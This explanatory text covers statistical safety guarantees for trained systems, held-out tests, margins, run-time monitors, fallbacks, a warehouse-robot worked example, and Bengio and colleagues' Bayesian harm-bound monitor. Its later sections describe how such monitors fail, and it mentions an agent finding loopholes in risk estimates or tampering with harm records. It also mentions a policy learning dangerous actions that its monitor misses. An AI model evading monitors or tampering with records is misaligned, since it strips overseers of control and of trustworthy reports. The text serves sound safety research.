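The chance of returning an unsafe model is at most, say, 5%, however the algorithm chose its candidate. The training method therefore needs no guarantee of its own, even if its costs were estimates or its optimiser had no valid proof. The testable learners described earlier run a similar check, but on their training data instead of the resulting model.

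The same conditions apply as in any held-out test, so the algorithm can't try another candidate on the second part of the data without a correction. Some versions use Student's t-test, which is less cautious but only approximately valid. With too little data, the algorithm always returns nothing. For instance, 1,000 trials can't show that a failure rate is below 0.1%, because even with no failures the upper limit is 0.3%.

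A developer can sometimes test many candidates without correcting for the number of tests. *PAC Reasoning* (2025), which limits how much performance a system loses when it reasons with less computation, orders candidates from safest to riskiest before using the test data. It tests them in that order, stops at the first failure and returns the last one that passed. The algorithm can return an unsafe candidate only if the safest of the unsafe ones passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. A robot developer could do this with speed limits of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres per second, provided that higher speeds are never safer. If even the lowest speed fails, the robot stays parked.

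### Margins, monitors and fallbacks

Other safeguards allow for errors instead of ruling them out. They can work very well, but each one adds an assumption.

A *margin* is a stricter limit than the one that matters, like the extra cost in CPO. Suppose a robot travels at 1.5 metres per second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared. It needs 1.05 metres to stop, so braking when an obstacle is 1.5 metres away leaves a margin of 0.45 metres. Relying on a margin assumes that the error is smaller than the margin. On a wet floor where the robot brakes at only 0.6 metres per second squared, it needs about 2.2 metres to stop, which is more than the 1.5 metres available.

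A *run-time monitor* checks each action or situation and blocks the dangerous ones. If a policy would cause one collision in 1,000 trips and the monitor catches 99% of them, one collision in 100,000 trips remains. But the 99% rate has to hold for the cases that the policy gets wrong. If the policy and the monitor share a camera, and glare that blinds the camera causes half of the collisions, the monitor can prevent at most the other half. Training the policy with the monitor in place can make this worse, because the policy may learn dangerous actions that the monitor misses.

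A *fallback controller* takes over when the monitor detects danger. It is usually simple, such as a rule to brake and stand still, so it is easier to check than a neural network. It has to be safe in every situation where it might take over, and standing still is not safe in the path of a forklift. It also needs enough time to work.

### A worked decision: robots in a warehouse

A company wants 20 robots to carry goods in a warehouse where people also work. Each robot will make 100 trips a day. The developer trained the robots' policy in a simulator, using a Lagrange multiplier to limit collisions to one per 1,000 trips. Each robot also has an emergency stop that uses its own laser scanner and brakes the robot when anything comes within 1.5 metres.

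| | Trained policy | Emergency stop |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | At most one collision per 1,000 trips, on average over the policies met in training | The robot stops before it touches anything in its path |
| Condition | Exact expected costs, and a simulator that matches the warehouse | The scanner detects the object at 1.5 metres, and the brakes manage at least 0.94 metres per second squared |
| Substitution | Estimated costs, a real warehouse, and only the final policy | Worn brakes, wet floors and heavy loads |
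| Measurement | Collisions in 10,000 trips in the warehouse | Staged stops in front of a dummy |
| Consequence of failure | A damaged shelf, or an injured person if the emergency stop also fails | An injured person |

The training theorem covers neither the final policy nor the real warehouse, so the company has to rely on measurements. The company sets separate limits for shelves and people because the consequences are so different.

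One damaged shelf per 1,000 trips would mean two a day, which the company can afford. It plans a five-day test of 10,000 trips and decides in advance to accept at most four collisions. With four, the 95% upper limit on the collision rate is 0.092%; with five, it is 0.105%, which is too high. The test is demanding, since a policy whose true rate is half the permitted one would fail 56% of the time, although one with a fifth of the permitted rate would fail only 5% of the time. If the robots hit shelves three times and never touch a person, the policy passes with a limit of 0.078%.

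A supervisor follows each robot during the test, and the company counts every intervention by the supervisor as a collision. Otherwise it would be measuring the failure rate with a supervisor, when it needs the rate without one. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* makes this point about software agents that work under human review.

The same test gives an upper limit of 0.03% for contact with people, which would still allow a contact every two days. Suppose the company accepts at most one contact per million trips, or one every 500 days. Testing for that rate directly would take 3 million trips, or about four years.

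It can instead measure separately how often people get in the way and how often the robot then fails to stop. Suppose overhead cameras show that a person came within 1.5 metres of a moving robot on 20 of the 10,000 trips. The true rate of these encounters is then at most 0.31%, with 97.5% confidence. To meet the target, the robot may fail to stop in at most about one in 3,100 encounters. Showing this with the same confidence takes about 11,400 staged stops without a failure, which 20 robots, each making one stop a minute, can complete in ten hours. The two limits then hold together with at least 95% confidence.

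This works only if the staged stops resemble real encounters, so they should include wet floors, full loads and dark clothing. The company also has to consider people who step out from behind a shelf one metre away, because a robot at full speed needs 1.05 metres to stop. The company can limit robots to 0.5 metres per second near corners, because they need only 0.18 metres to stop at that speed.

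If the robots pass the tests, the company can reasonably use them near people. It should repeat the tests after retraining the policy, changing the brakes or moving to another building, and keep recording both collisions and encounters. If it can't stage the stops, it should keep people out of the robots' area. These calculations don't use the training theorem. It was useful because a policy trained to limit collisions was more likely to pass.

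### A harm bound that needs an exact posterior

Nobody can run thousands of trials of a catastrophe. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a run-time monitor for powerful AI systems that would calculate an upper limit on the probability of harm before each action and block the action if the limit is too high.

The monitor has a list of theories about how the world works. It starts with a prior probability for each and updates these to a posterior as data arrive. Suppose four theories remain plausible, and they disagree about a proposed action:

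| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% |
| B | 30% | 2% |
| C | 8% | 40% |
| D | 2% | 90% |

The average probability of harm is 6.2%, but if C is true, the real probability is 40%. The monitor therefore uses the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible enough. It goes down the list and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those above it. With α = 5%, it keeps C (8/98 is about 8%) and drops D, so the limit is 40%.

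Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ this limit is never below the true probability of harm. The proof uses the fact that the posterior of the true theory has at most a probability δ of ever falling below δ times its prior. Unless that happens, the posterior stays above α and the monitor keeps the theory. This result doesn't require independent data, but another version of the bound does, and that version holds only after some unknown number of observations.

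The questions about the robots apply here too. The guarantee is strong because it covers every action at every step. Its main condition is that the true theory is on the list, with a prior that isn't too small. If that prior is one in 1,000 and δ is 5%, α has to be below 0.005%. With α that low, the monitor also keeps D, and the limit rises to 90%.

One test of the monitor used a small simulated problem with 1,024 possible theories, in which an agent chose among ten actions and some choices could cause an explosion. With α close to 0, the monitor blocked almost everything. With α close to 1, it blocked very little, explosions were frequent, and it usually underestimated the risk of actions with a 50% chance of harm. Values in between did about as well as using the average. Even a monitor given the true theory allowed many explosions when it permitted a 10% risk per action, because 25 such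 actions have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

The biggest problem is substituting an estimated posterior for the exact one the theorem uses. For a realistic list of theories, a neural network or a sampling method would have to estimate the posterior. Suppose the estimates for the four theories are 62%, 32%, 4% and 2%. No estimate is off by more than four percentage points, but C now falls below the 5% threshold, so the limit drops from 40% to 2%. Approximate inference often makes this kind of error. For example, variational inference can miss a smaller peak in the posterior.

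Bengio and colleagues list approximation error among their open problems. They ask how to correct for it conservatively and how to prevent the agent from finding loopholes in the risk estimate. They also point out that approximating the list of plausible theories is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. In 2025, Bengio and other researchers proposed a larger design called Scientist AI, in which neural networks would estimate such probabilities and could act as a monitor for other AI systems. That makes the size of the estimation error even more important.

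Developers can test a monitor on minor harms, but its error rate may be different for catastrophes. Records of harm can also be wrong. The theory "this causes harm" and the theory "this causes a record of harm" predict the same data until someone tampers with the records. With a small enough α, the monitor keeps both theories while the records are accurate, so it could block the first attempt at tampering if the true theory counts tampering as harm. But this protection again depends on the exact posterior. If a neural network supplies the posterior and nobody has bounded its error, a calculated limit of 2% is only an estimate.
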